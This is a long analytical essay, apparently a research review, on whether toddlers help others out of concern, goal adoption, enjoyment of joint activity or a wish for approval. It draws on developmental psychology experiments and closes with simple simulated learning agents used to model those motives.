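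The man's behaviour afterwards is also relevant to goal slippage, because he took the can but never put it on the tower. The children calmed down anyway, so they can't have been very attached to the goal of finishing the tower. They may still have adopted the smaller goal of getting the can into his hand.

*Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (2016), by Hepach and three colleagues, next tested whether children help just to put things back in order. In one experiment, 51 two-year-olds tended to fetch the object an adult needed instead of one that would have restored the earlier order equally well. Those with wider pupils were faster. In another experiment, with 64 children, pupils widened when one adult responded to another's need by bringing the wrong object. They did not widen when an object flew to the adult on its own, according to a summary in *Lifespan differences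 in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos*. A flying object ought to be at least as surprising as a helper bringing the wrong object, so surprise alone does not explain the widening well.

### What a wide pupil means

Pletti and colleagues object that wide pupils can reflect attention, mental effort or excitement as easily as concern. A child who wanted to join in would be excited while the can lay on the floor, and would calm down once she had handed it over or someone else had ended her chance to do so. Keeping an unfinished event in mind also takes effort, which might widen the pupils.

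A wish to join in explains the 2012 result less well than Pletti and colleagues suggest. When nobody helped, the man eventually stopped reaching and the parent carried the child away, so the chance to join in had largely passed as well, yet the children's pupils stayed wide. The effort of remembering is harder to dismiss as an explanation.

Their criticism of the fetching experiment is stronger. Only half of the 12 objects on the floor were relevant to the adult's activity. Children who picked up an irrelevant object first had pupils just as wide as those who started with a relevant one, and wider pupils were associated with greater speed in both cases. The children also kept collecting objects after they had picked up all the relevant ones. Pletti and colleagues reasonably ask whether this was still helping or had become a game.

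They also discuss an experiment in which two- and three-year-olds believed they had spilled water on an adult's playground. If a second adult grabbed the towel just before the child could, the child's pupils were wider than if the child had handed it over. Hepach's group attributed this to guilt. Pletti and colleagues count it as evidence against concern, since the adult got the towel either way. But the result shows that pupil size can indicate a child's wish to do the helping herself, so it is more informative that no such sign appeared in 2012.

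Pletti and colleagues add that nobody had directly replicated any of the results. Each experiment used new manipulations and analyses, and the link between wide pupils and fast helping came from only one of them. They recommend adding a condition in which the child can interact with the adult without helping, and another in which the adult makes no request.

Hepach, Engelmann and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for a developmental shift in the motivation underlying helping*, partly met this criticism by using a different measure. After an adult had received help, a motion sensor recorded how upright children were as they walked away. The researchers assumed that people who feel good hold their chests higher. The 31 two-year-olds had almost the same posture whether they had helped (0.30 cm below their baseline) or watched somebody else help (0.31 cm below). The 33 five-year-olds held themselves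 about half a centimetre higher if they had helped. In a second experiment, five-year-olds also held themselves higher after helping in front of an audience. Hepach and colleagues conclude that two-year-olds want to see people helped, and that by age five children also want to look helpful.

They call the result for two-year-olds a replication, but no child in this experiment saw the adult go without help. Without that comparison, equal posture could mean that the two-year-olds were equally pleased or equally indifferent. The paper mentions the wish to interact and the adoption of other people's goals, but its experiments test only whether children care about their reputation. It answers the approval account well, at least for two-year-olds, but hardly answers Pletti and colleagues.

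### Helping someone who has left the room

A child who helps for company or credit should help less when the other person isn't there. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (Hepach, Haberl and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 18-month-olds.

In the first of two experiments, 144 toddlers could lift a handle to roll a ball back to an adult. For half of them, the adult dropped the ball into the apparatus by accident and tried to reach it. For the rest, she threw it in as part of a game. She was either friendly and attentive, visible but uninterested in the child, or hidden behind a curtain. The table shows how many toddlers lifted the handle at least once in the first two trials.

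| | Attentive adult | Uninterested adult | Hidden adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adult needs the ball back | 10 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Returning the ball is a game | 17 of 24 | 14 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

Hepach and colleagues conclude that the adult's visibility matters for playing but not for helping. The evidence for this contrast is weak. Visibility had a significant effect on playing and no significant effect on helping, but the two effects don't differ significantly from each other. The estimated effect was 0.72 for playing and 0.10 for helping, each with a standard error of 0.31. The difference is 0.62 with a standard error of about 0.44, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six. When the adult was hidden, the toddlers were no more likely to return a ball she needed than one she had thrown in for fun.

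The second experiment was much better. An adult arranged toys or other objects on a table in front of a toddler. A colleague then called her away, and she left the last object at the edge of the table. Once she was gone, the colleague pulled a hidden string from outside the room to make the object fall. The two adults swapped roles after each trial, so the one who had left never came back to see what the toddler had done.

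In the first two trials, 12 of 16 toddlers put the object back for an adult who had left the room, and 10 of 16 did so for one who had stayed but turned away. In a control condition, the adult said before leaving that she did not want the object on the table, and only four of 16 put it back. Toddlers therefore put the object back for the absent adult three times as often as in the control condition. The two rates should have been about the same if toddlers helped only for company or thanks. The groups were small, however, so the adult's departure could still have reduced helping by as much as 19 percentage points.

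The toddlers may have put the object back because the adult had just shown them where it belonged. Michael and Székely suggest that a toddler might also feel part of a shared activity after the adult has left, especially if they have just played together. They cite Barragan and Dweck (2014), who found that infants were more likely to help someone who had rolled a ball back and forth with them than someone who had played alongside them. This is possible, but it is very hard to test for an enjoyment of joint activity that persists when the other person is gone, or for a habit of helping that grew out of praise at home.

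Other experiments removed the request or the adult. Warneken (2015) describes how children from the age of two returned cans that had rolled off a table without their owner noticing, but did not do so in matched controls where nobody needed help. These children can't have been responding to a reach or a plea. In *Toddlers Help a Peer*, Hepach, Kante and Tomasello (2016) paired 192 children, aged 18 or 30 months, so that one child needed an object that only the other could reach. The child who could reach it helped more often than in a control condition without need, and also helped when the task was interesting only for the partner. A wish to take part in adult activities can't explain this, though a more general liking for company might.

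### Caring about the person or the goal

If toddlers are concerned about need, they should prefer to help whoever needs it more. Paulus tested this with two adults who reached for the same drumstick. One had no drumstick, while the other had several more close by. In this and five similar tasks, both adults wanted the object equally. The 3.5-year-olds favoured the needier adult, but the 1.5-year-olds did not. By Paulus's counts, the younger children helped the needier adult 30 times and the other 40 times.

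We would expect this if 18-month-olds respond to goals or enjoy joining in, since both adults had a goal and both were available to play with. But the task was hard, because the child had to notice the spare drumsticks and understand that they made one adult's problem less serious. Only 20 of the younger children helped at all. A toddler who cares about people in need could easily fail to see which of two people needs more help.

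*Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* tests a more demanding idea of what helpers want. In this 2025 paper, Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues describe a helper as someone who finds it rewarding to increase another's utility, meaning the value of reaching a goal minus the cost of getting there. One way to write this is:

helper's utility = w × (value of the other's goal − other's cost) − helper's own cost

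The number w represents how much the helper cares. If two ways of helping take the helper the same effort, she should choose the one that saves the recipient more effort. A child who has only adopted the recipient's goal has no reason to prefer that option, as long as both achieve the goal.

The researchers first showed animations to 12-month-olds, assuming that infants look longer at events they don't expect. In the animations, a square cleared the way for a circle that was trying to reach a strawberry. The researchers summarised the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor above 1 means the data fit an effect better than no effect.

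| What the infants could have found odd (24 infants each) | Average looking time for the odd and the normal event | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| The helper opens the longer of two paths | 20.8 s and 17.8 s | 0.54 |
| The helper removes an obstacle that was not in the way | 15.9 s and 16.4 s | 0.11 |
| The circle itself takes a needless detour | 17.3 s and 10.0 s | 324 |

The infants evidently understood that the strawberry was the circle's goal, but they showed no sign of expecting the helper to make the circle's journey easier. However, 12-month-olds are slightly too young for most helping experiments, and watching a helper is different from helping.

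Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues then tested 64 three-year-olds over video calls. The children could help a character reach an apple by moving one of two rocks. They chose the rock on the shorter path in 59 per cent of trials with one apple and 45 per cent of trials with two, both close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they watched two other characters and had to say which one had helped, they were right a little more often than chance (61 and 64 per cent). Three-year-olds therefore seem to have some idea that helping makes things easier for someone, but they don't reliably choose the way that is easiest for the other person. Concern for others doesn't require such fine calculation, since many kind adults also help inefficiently.

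*Infants help a non-human agent*, a 2013 paper by Kenward and Gredebäck, provides some support for goal slippage. The 17-month-olds saw a ball-shaped character fail to get past a barrier, and lifted it over. They did this less often in a control condition. Infants are unlikely to help a ball for company or thanks, but they may still treat it as somebody who needs help when they see it trying to get somewhere.

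Some evidence also favors concern for the person over goal slippage as an explanation. Hepach and colleagues cite an experiment by Vaish and colleagues (2009) in which 18- and 25-month-olds were more likely to help people they felt sympathy for. Goal slippage alone doesn't explain this, because a dropped marker is equally easy to understand whoever dropped it. Hao and Du considerably increased helping among older children by saying that the sick child was very miserable. Promising praise also increased helping, but much less. The praise worked about equally well at ages three, four and five, so the wish for approval may influence helping earlier than Hepach's group thinks.

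### Pleasure in helping and giving

If toddlers want others to succeed, they should be pleased when others do. In one experiment, two-year-olds opened a box and found a marble for their own game, a clothes peg that an adult needed, or a useless piece of plastic. They then walked over to show it to the adult. Their posture was about equally upright with the marble and the peg, and less upright with the plastic, according to the British Psychological Society's *Two-year-olds seem to find helping others as rewarding as helping themselves* (2017).

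This experiment comes close to the control that Pletti and colleagues asked for, because the children interacted with the adult even when they had nothing useful to offer. If they cared only about the interaction, the plastic should have pleased them as much as the peg. But they found the peg by luck and did not decide to help, so the experiment is direct evidence only of their pleasure, not of why children choose to help.

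Research on giving also has a history of small studies. *Giving Leads to Happiness in Young Children* (Aknin, Hamlin and Dunn, 2012) reported that toddlers looked happier when giving treats than when receiving them. The study tested only 20 children, and an adult told them to give, so the children may have been happy because they were doing as they were told. *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves* (Tan, Van de Vondervoort and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 134 toddlers between 16 and 24 months old and added a step in which the experimenter told the children to give themselves a treat. Raters who saw only the children's faces scored the children's happiness from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 5 was a small smile.

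| What had just happened | Average happiness |
|---|---|
| The child gave a puppet, Monkey, a treat supplied by the experimenter | 5.16 |
| The child gave Monkey one of their own treats | 5.07 |
| The child watched the experimenter give Monkey a treat | 4.94 |
| The child received eight treats | 4.32 |
| The child gave themselves a treat | 4.21 |

Following an instruction isn't enough to make toddlers smile. Giving up their own treats didn't make them any happier than giving away the experimenter's, contrary to the earlier study. Just seeing Monkey get a treat accounted for about three-quarters of the difference in happiness between giving to Monkey and giving to oneself. This fits the idea that toddlers enjoy seeing others do well, whoever is responsible.

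But whenever Monkey got a treat, it said "Oh, yum, yum, yum" and pushed the treat through the bottom of its bowl, which it didn't do when the child got something. Tan and colleagues checked whether the children were happier when Monkey seemed more enthusiastic, and found no relation. Since Monkey followed the same script every time, its enthusiasm probably varied too little for this to be a good test. A better control would have Monkey perform the same routine over an empty bowl.

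### How the four motives would generalise

Approval is the least plausible main motive for children under two, because they help people who have left the room and people who never thank them. Enjoying joint activity probably contributes to much of their helping, but it doesn't easily explain why they help people who have left the room either. It is still unclear whether concern or goal slippage is the better explanation. The sympathy result supports concern, and the 18-month-olds' indifference to who needed more help supports goal slippage, but neither is strong evidence.

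Children may well help for different reasons at different ages. Dahl and Paulus, in *From Interest to Obligation*, propose that children are first interested in interaction, then in seeing others complete their goals, then in others' well-being, and finally in what people ought to do. Hepach's group also thinks that children acquire new motives as they grow, but that concern for others comes first.

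All four motives could be intrinsic in the broad sense that the child needs no material reward, since company and approval can be enjoyable for their own sake. Concern best fits the narrower idea of a drive to help, in which the other person's success is itself the reward. Goal slippage arguably fits it too, although the child would care about the adult only as the marker's destination.

These motives would lead children to act differently outside the laboratory. Suppose an adult reaches for a bottle that the child knows will make her ill. A child concerned for her would keep it away, while a child who had taken over her goal would hand it to her. If the adult wanted to sleep, the concerned child would leave her alone, but a child who helped for the company would keep bringing her things. A child who wanted approval might do the right thing in both situations, but only while someone was there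 to approve.

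## How much of toddlers' helping has been taught?

Toddlers who want other people to succeed may have learned to want it. The main argument against this is that children begin to help soon after their first birthday, when they have had little time to be rewarded for it or to pick up a social norm. Warneken and Tomasello (2013), in *Parental Presence and Encouragement Do Not Influence Helping in Young Children*, add that psychologists who explain helping by internalised norms usually think internalising them takes until adolescence.

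Warneken also suggests why evolution would favour helping from an early age. In traditional societies, young children's work affects how much food their families have, so a helpful child benefits relatives who share its genes. But families that need this work also have a good reason to teach their children to help.

### How much teaching fits into a few months?

Two months may be enough to learn to help, depending on how often adults respond. Suppose a child starts helping at 12 months, helps once a day, and learns by the same rule as the agent rewarded for markers, at a slow learning rate of α = 0.02. If every act gets a "thank you" worth 1, the learned value of helping reaches about 0.70 by 14 months. If only one act in ten gets thanks, it reaches about 0.07. The argument that toddlers help too early to have been taught therefore needs evidence about how often parents respond to their helping.

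Dahl (2015), in *The Developing Social Context of Infant Helping in Two U.S. Samples*, collected descriptions of helping from 76 mothers and filmed 51 families at home. Most of the infants helped from around their first birthday, so an 18-month-old who walks into a laboratory may have had six months of practice. According to the review *How, not whether* (2018), families scaffold helping from the first year of life, which means they support the child's learning with things such as requests, encouragement and praise. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* also links encouragement and praise early in the second year to helping, both at the time and later.

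Warneken and Tomasello cite evidence against the idea that parents teach helping by rewarding it. Grusec (1991) found that mothers of four-year-olds almost never gave them a tangible reward for being kind or helpful, and responded with praise or affection only about 10 per cent of the time. But four-year-olds are a poor guide to infants, because parents may praise helping more when it is new, as they do with walking.

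Eisenberg and colleagues (1992) studied younger children and found that the more often parents rewarded 19- to 27-month-olds for doing as they were asked, the less prosocial the children were towards their peers two years later. This seems to count against the idea that praise makes children helpful, but as Warneken and Tomasello acknowledge, some parents may have asked and praised more because their children were less helpful to begin with.

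Toddlers start helping so young that they are unlikely to be doing it for material rewards or because they have absorbed a moral rule. But they could still have learned to help from several months of being asked, thanked and smiled at.

### Encouragement in the laboratory

In earlier experiments a parent was nearly always in the room, so toddlers might have helped to please the parent. Warneken and Tomasello tested this in 2013 with 24-month-olds, the youngest children who would stay without a parent. They followed the procedure of the 2008 reward experiment, in which every child who had helped five times got nine more trials. But this time only the child and the woman who needed help were in the room for the later trials. To help her, the children had to leave a ball pool, a rocking car or a toy tractor.

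The first experiment varied what the parent did during the first phase. Most parents encouraged their children gently, and the researchers also wanted to test a bossier style ("Go there, pick it up!"), so the second experiment used a trained assistant instead of the parent. It added a barrier for the child to walk around, and the woman gave fewer signs that she needed help.

| During the first phase | Children | Share of the nine later trials in which they helped |
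|---|---|---|
| The parent encouraged the child | 12 | 84% |
| The parent watched silently | 12 | 89% |
| The parent was out of the room | 12 | 92% |
| An assistant ordered the child to help | 16 | 65% |
| An assistant encouraged the child | 16 | 75% |
| There was no assistant | 16 | 72% |

The experiments clearly show that two-year-olds don't need a parent in the room to help. They are much less informative about whether encouragement increases helping. In the first experiment, nearly all the children helped nearly every time, so encouragement could hardly have raised the rate. In the second, the encouraged children helped 3 percentage points more than those with no assistant, with a 95 per cent interval from 13 points less to 19 points more (calculated from the published averages and spreads).

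Children may have helped more readily while they were being ordered to. The ordered children needed 5.1 trials on average to help five times, compared with 6.2 for the children with no assistant, although the overall difference among the three groups was not significant (p = 0.09). In the later trials, the only three children who never helped had all been in the group that received orders. The other 13 in that group helped about 80 per cent of the time. Orders may have discouraged a few children from helping, but three children are too few to tell.

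The researchers also dropped 19 children who helped fewer than five times in the first phase. If encouragement matters most to reluctant helpers, this excluded the children most likely to show its effect. Two-year-olds have already been helping for about a year, and Warneken and Tomasello accept that their experiments don't show what parents did before the session.

Audun Dahl and colleagues tested younger children in *Explicit scaffolding increases simple helping in younger infants* (2017). They gave 69 infants between 13 and 18 months old a series of simple chances to help, and encouraged and praised half of them. Among those younger than 15 months, the encouraged infants helped about twice as often as the others. They also helped more in later trials, after the encouragement stopped. The older infants helped about equally with or without encouragement. Aime, Broesch and colleagues cite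 this as a sign that socialisation matters in *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds* (2017).

Encouragement does seem to matter when infants first begin to help, but it gives them information as well as a reward. A 13-month-old who hears "Can you get it for me?" learns what the adult wants, which the infant may not have worked out. Warneken and Tomasello similarly argue that instruction can give a missing skill to a child who already wants to help. Dahl's group combined encouragement with praise, so either the information or the reward could explain the result. A follow-up could give some infants only the prompt before the act and others only the praise after it. If the prompt alone produced the whole effect, the infants had probably lacked understanding rather than motivation.

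An even better time to test is before infants help at all. In *Scaffolding the emergence of infant helping* (2021), Dahl, Goeltz and Brownell studied how encouragement and praise affect helping as it emerges. They recruited 83 infants aged six to nine months and visited them at home weekly, up to ten times. This design still can't show whether infants would start helping without any encouragement, because they spend the rest of the week with their families, who may encourage them.

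### A few minutes of play

Other experiments increased toddlers' helping without teaching them to help. In *Rethinking natural altruism* (Barragan and Dweck, 2014), an adult played with one- and two-year-olds before needing help. *Origins of human altruism* (Bownds, 2014) describes how the adult and child either shared one set of toys (reciprocal play) or played side by side with two identical sets (parallel play). The adult was friendly to both groups, but children were very helpful after reciprocal play and helped little after parallel play. In a second study, reciprocal play with one adult also led children to help someone new. In a slightly different version with older children, reciprocal play doubled the likelihood of helping, according to UCLA's *Stanford psychologists show that altruism is not simply innate* (2014).

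Barragan and Dweck say their results call into question the claim that social experience can't explain early altruism. The title of the UCLA item goes further, but a few minutes of play can hardly create a motive, so it must activate one the child already has, which could be innate or learned. Barragan suggests that reciprocal play made the children trust the adult. His later thesis, *Reciprocal play fuels the social construction of early altruism* (2016), reports that altruism also flourishes when parents play this way, which would give children much longer to learn from it.

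The finding affects how we should interpret most toddler experiments. Paulus notes that they usually begin with a warm-up that gets the child used to handing things to the experimenter, and that helping drops sharply without it. The warm-up can't explain why children return a dropped marker more often than a thrown one, since it comes before both. But it does mean that the percentage of toddlers who help in a laboratory doesn't measure how helpful toddlers are by nature. Hammond and Brownell (2018), in *Happily Unhelpful*, point out that infants in these experiments often still don't help, and instead look wary, turn to their parents or carry on playing.

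*Synchrony Increases Infant Helping* (Cirelli, 2014) provides some evidence that reciprocal play does more than get a child into the rhythm of passing things back and forth. If that were its only effect, it should increase useless handing over as much as helpful handing over. In the study, an assistant held each of 48 infants, aged 14 months, and bounced them gently to music while they faced an experimenter. Infants who had moved in time with the experimenter were more helpful afterwards. The bouncing involved no passing, so moving in time must have affected something more general, such as how much the infants liked the experimenter or felt connected to her.

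During the test itself, infants don't seem to need anything in return for helping. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, an adult begged for fruit and gave nothing back. Of the 23 infants who gave him fruit, ten did so on every trial. The paper acknowledges that earlier give-and-take at home may still have influenced the infants' sharing.

### Mothers in Durham and Uganda

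If parents teach infants to help, infants should help more where parents ask more insistently. In *Helping Infants to Help*, Vreden, Köster and colleagues (2026) tested this with 273 infants and their mothers in and around Durham in northern England, in a farming community in western Uganda, and in the Ugandan city of Mbarara. The infants were 16 months old at the first session, and 221 returned at 22 months.

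Each mother first had three minutes to get her child to put a cup, a toy shovel and a sieve into a box. Observers rated how assertively she asked (how seriously and insistently) and how deliberately (how much she pleaded and explained). An experimenter then dropped cups, a bottle and a bottle lid, and reached for them without asking for help or thanking the child. Each child had five chances to help.

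| | Rural Uganda | Urban Uganda | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants at 16 months | 49 | 162 | 62 |
| Mothers who expected their 16-month-old to help | 89% | 98% | 54% |
| Assertive asking (0 to 3) | 2.06 | 1.77 | 1.23 |
| Deliberate asking (0 to 3) | 0.37 | 0.19 | 2.61 |

Infants with more assertive mothers helped the experimenter more in all three places. The odds of helping were about 1.5 times as high for each extra point of assertiveness (95 per cent interval 1.1 to 1.9), which is equivalent to helping about 60 per cent of the time rather than half the time. Deliberate asking was not linked to helping in the United Kingdom, although Köster and colleagues had found such a link in Germany in 2016. Almost all British mothers deliberately asked for help, so there was too little variation to detect an effect easily. Too few Ugandan mothers did so to test for a link there.

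Infants in rural Uganda were the most helpful to the experimenter, with odds of helping about 3.7 times those of British infants. The paper's abstract describes this as a difference between Uganda and the United Kingdom, but infants in Mbarara did not differ significantly from British infants, although Mbarara mothers were more assertive and nearly all expected help. The mothers' style of asking therefore explains only a small part of the gap between rural Ugandan and British infants. Rural Ugandan mothers scored 0.83 points higher on assertiveness than British mothers, which would account for about a fifth of the gap (0.39 × 0.83 = 0.32 on the logarithmic scale of the analysis, leaving a difference of 1.32). The true share could well be larger, because a three-minute rating is a crude measure of how a mother behaves all year.

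The results reversed when the mothers made the requests. British infants put far more objects into the box than either Ugandan group. Vreden and colleagues suggest that putting toys away is a familiar game in Britain, while Ugandan infants are used to more serious requests. Neither task measures how helpful infants in a country are overall.

The study also cannot show that assertive mothers make infants more helpful. A mother may insist more because her child is already a capable helper, or the two may share a sociable temperament. Infants' stubbornness is unlikely to explain the link, however. Observers counted repeated requests as assertive, so mothers of stubborn infants should have scored higher, which would have linked assertiveness to less helping.

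A bigger weakness is that the experimenter always reached for what she dropped. Without control trials in which she didn't need the object, we can't tell whether infants of assertive mothers cared more about her problem or were quicker to obey when she reached for something. This ambiguity matters especially where parents value obedience.

### Where everyone helps

Aime and colleagues included a control condition when they tested 19 children from villages without electricity or piped water on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu. They examined proactive helping, which means helping someone who hasn't noticed a problem. A local woman tidying cans dropped one and either picked it up with dismay or, in the control condition, said "I don't need that one." Later, more cans rolled off the table without her noticing. Five of the ten children who had seen her pick up the can helped at least once, while none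 of the other nine did. When she reached for a crayon, eight of ten children helped, compared with none of nine when she didn't reach.

The difference between the conditions is convincing even with so few children, but they were between two and five years old and averaged nearly four, so they had had plenty of time to learn. They may also have taken "I don't need that one" as an instruction to leave cans alone. Aime and colleagues mention that an emphasis on obedience might have discouraged children from stepping in.

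The largest comparison tested even older children. In *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers*, Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) studied 336 children aged four to nine in Germany, Namibia, Kenya, Bolivia and Argentina. Each child watched another child of the same age play a marble game. Either the player's marbles spilled, which was easy to fix, or the player couldn't open a box that the watching child knew how to open.

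| Group | Chance of helping with spilled marbles | Chance of helping with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Hai\|\|om (Namibia) | 70% | 85% |
| Germans | 62% | 85% |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 45% | 75% |
| Quechua (Bolivia) | 76% | 88% |
| Samburu (Kenya) | 61% | 81% |
| Wichí (Argentina) | 67% | 84% |

Children everywhere helped more when the other child couldn't manage alone. They also became more selective with age. Help with the box stayed steady, while help with the marbles fell by 20 to 27 percentage points between ages four and nine. The form of help varied more. German children opened the box and explained it at the same time in about a third of cases, three to four times as often as the others, which fits with German parents' habit of explaining things at length. (The statistical model pulls each group's figures towards the overall average, so the groups probably look slightly more alike here than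 in the raw counts.)

Zeidler and colleagues expected young children to be similar everywhere and to diverge as they learned local norms. But infants in the Durham study already differed considerably between sites, while these older children were strikingly alike. The tasks and partners were too different for a firm comparison, but the contrast casts some doubt on the idea that culture merely modifies an initially uniform tendency.

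Toddlers may help similarly across cultures because they have an innate drive to help, but it could also be because children everywhere have similar experiences with other people, which Aime and colleagues call the "similar experience hypothesis". The ideal test would be to study a community where adults neither expect nor encourage infants to help. Even in the United Kingdom, where expectations were lowest, more than half the mothers of 16-month-olds expected their children to help.

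### A social motive channelled into helping

Interactionists think it is a mistake to ask whether helping is innate or taught. *How, not whether* argues that other people always contribute to its development, and that the useful question is how they do so. In one version of this view, infants are drawn to people and to whatever people are doing. Adults let them join in, hand them things, ask for things back and thank them. These routines develop into a habit of acting when someone needs something, and perhaps eventually into concern for the person. The innate part would be a general interest in other people rather than anything specific to helping.

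This fits the evidence from the youngest children fairly well. Encouragement works when children are just beginning to help, and playing or bouncing together increases helping. But this evidence is also compatible with a dedicated drive to help. Like the gosling's urge to follow, such a drive would still depend on learning, and a child might act on it only with people she trusts.

A summary of one of Dahl's research grants, published on Grantome, contrasts three views. Caregivers who scaffold more should have more helpful infants if helping comes from socialisation, but not if it is a natural tendency. The third view, guided participation, also predicts this link, but with infants first showing interest in an activity and caregivers then responding with scaffolding. The link that Vreden and colleagues found counts against only the strictest version of the natural-tendency view, because practice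 could make a naturally willing child more effective.

A sharper test would compare how easily infants learn two equally social acts. An experimenter could encourage some 13-month-olds to hand her things she is trying to reach, and others to hand her things as part of a game in which she needs nothing. Both groups would get the same smiles and praise, which would then stop. If infants have only a general social motive, the two groups should learn and later stop at about the same speed. If infants have a specific drive to help, the helpful act should be easier to learn and should last longer, because the adult's success would still reward them after the praise ended.

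The game would have to be no more fun than the helping. This is difficult because the 18-month-olds in the ball experiment by Hepach's group were keener to play with an attentive adult than to help her. Researchers could first measure how often untrained infants play the game and how often they help, and adjust the game until the two rates match.

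## What would different kinds of learning agent do in the same experiments?

Four very simple simulated agents, each with a different reward function, can show how different motives would affect behavior in the toddler and chimpanzee experiments. All the numbers for these agents are illustrative and indicate the direction of an effect, not its size in a child.

### Four agents and their rewards

In every task, the agent can do something to an object, such as handing over a marker or pulling out a peg, and a partner may benefit. Acting has a downside for the agent, c, which covers the effort and the toy it leaves behind.

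| Agent | Reward for acting | What the symbols mean |
|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | R = p − c | p is 1 if the agent receives a cube, food or some other payment, and 0 otherwise |
| Success agent | R = i × g − c | g is 1 if the partner reaches its goal, and i is the fixed strength of the drive |
| Attraction agent | R = m × t − c | t is 1 if the agent touches the object, and m (from 0 to 1) is how busy the partner is with it |
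| Approval agent | R = a − c | a is 1 if somebody is visibly pleased with the agent, and 0 otherwise |

All four agents learn from experience. The payment agent helps only after it has learned that helping brings payment. The success agent also has to learn which acts let a partner succeed, but its reward for the partner's success is built in, and experience cannot change it.

The success agent has a simplified version of Byrnes's Sympathy Reward, without the displeasure at a friend's suffering. Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1* that this displeasure gives people a reason to help but also to look away. An agent that lost half a point whenever it saw its partner fail could avoid the loss by leaving the room. The formula in the table has no such penalty, so the success agent gains nothing by leaving.

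The approval agent corresponds to Approval Reward. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 2* that when the wish for credit works out well, people call it "a desire to help", so this agent should be hard to tell apart from the success agent. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) uses a similar formula, in which each agent's reward is what it gets from the environment plus a social term that depends on how its own contribution compares with the group's average.

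### Five rewards, then none

Suppose payment agents go through the 2008 procedure. They help five times, receiving either cubes or no response, and then nine more times without any reward. They learn by the rule introduced earlier, V ← V + α(r − V), with α = 0.2. V starts at 0.5 to represent what the agent learned before the experiment. To keep the arithmetic simple, r leaves out the effort of acting, which is the same for every agent.

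Each act moves V a fifth of the way toward the reward. After five rewarded acts V is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or 0.84, and after five unrewarded acts it is 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or 0.16. Nine more unrewarded acts multiply both values by 0.8⁹. In the lower half of the table, agents in both groups also have a fixed drive of 0.5, so they value the partner's success as well as the cubes.

| | Value of helping after the first five acts | After nine more acts without reward |
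|---|---|---|
| Rewarded group | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Neutral group | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Rewarded group with a fixed drive | 1.34 | 0.61 |
| Neutral group with a fixed drive | 0.66 | 0.52 |

The rewarded payment agents never fall below the neutral ones, whatever the starting value or speed of learning, because each unrewarded act shrinks both values by the same proportion and so can't reverse their order. An agent that learns only from the trials in which it helps could eventually fall behind, but only after helping at least eight more times than a neutral agent. Over nine trials it would still have helped more.

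The toddlers did the reverse, helping in 53 per cent of trials after cubes and 89 per cent after no response. This counts against the payment agent, at least in this simple form. It counts equally against the agents with a fixed drive, because the drive adds the same amount to both groups and leaves the gap between them unchanged. A pure success agent, which has no use for cubes, would help equally often in both groups.

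The praise group tests the approval agent. If praise is worth 1 and silence 0, its values are the same as the payment agent's, 0.84 after praise and 0.16 after silence, so it should help more in the praise group. The toddlers did not help more in that group, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference in that direction.

### Disappointed agents

To produce a drop below the neutral group, the agent has to compare what it gets with what it expected. One way to do this is to let an outcome without a cube feel like

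i − λr̄

where i is the value of helping for its own sake, r̄ is the cube reward the agent expects, and λ sets how much a missing reward hurts. If r̄ starts at 0 and follows the same learning rule, five cubes bring it to 0.67. With i = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, helping is now worth 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.67, or 0.10. In the neutral group r̄ is 0, and helping is still worth 0.50.

Rats behave as if they had a term like this. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* describes how Elliott (1928) switched rats in a maze from bran mash to sunflower seeds, which they liked less. The rats then ran more slowly than rats that had only ever had sunflower seeds. Psychologists call this successive negative contrast, and many attribute it to frustration, though others disagree. In a common version, rats get a 32 per cent sugar solution for ten days and then a 4 per cent solution for five, according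 to *Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?* At first, the switched rats typically drink less than rats that have had the weak solution throughout, but they later recover.

These rats worked for food throughout, so an animal's activity can fall below the control group's even if it never loved the activity for its own sake. The formula can't distinguish these cases either, because it works the same way wherever i came from. Suppose an agent has no built-in interest in its partner, but months of thanks at home have taught it that handing things over is worth 0.5. If that old value fades slowly, five cubes will also lower it to about 0.10.

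The usual definition of intrinsic motivation does not exclude such an agent either. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* quotes it from the early research as performing a task with "no apparent rewards except the activity itself". Nobody in the laboratory can see the thanks that an agent received last year, so those thanks do not count as apparent rewards.

The undermining effect is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an innate drive to help. An agent with a fixed drive and no expectation term doesn't show the effect, while an agent with a learned motive and an expectation term does. Research on people also suggests that intrinsic motivation in general doesn't require the effect. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, in which the average effect did not differ from zero,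 although these people surely do some things for their own sake.

Even with an expectation term, the drop depends on how the agent makes its choices. The value of 0.10 is for an agent that chooses by predicting how the next outcome will feel. Another agent might rely on a stored value, an average of how helping has felt so far, which still includes the five pleasant experiences with cubes. The table shows both agents throughout the test, assuming that they help every time and that the stored value also starts at 0.5.

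| Test trial | Cube reward expected | Value of helping if the agent looks ahead | Value of helping if it relies on a stored average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Without cubes, both agents would value helping at 0.50 throughout. The first agent's value drops at once and gradually recovers. The second agent's value starts above the neutral group's and falls below it only at the seventh trial, and over the nine trials this agent would help more than the neutral group. The toddlers' average fits the first agent better. Trial-by-trial data could test this further, but Warneken and Tomasello published only each group's average for the test phase.

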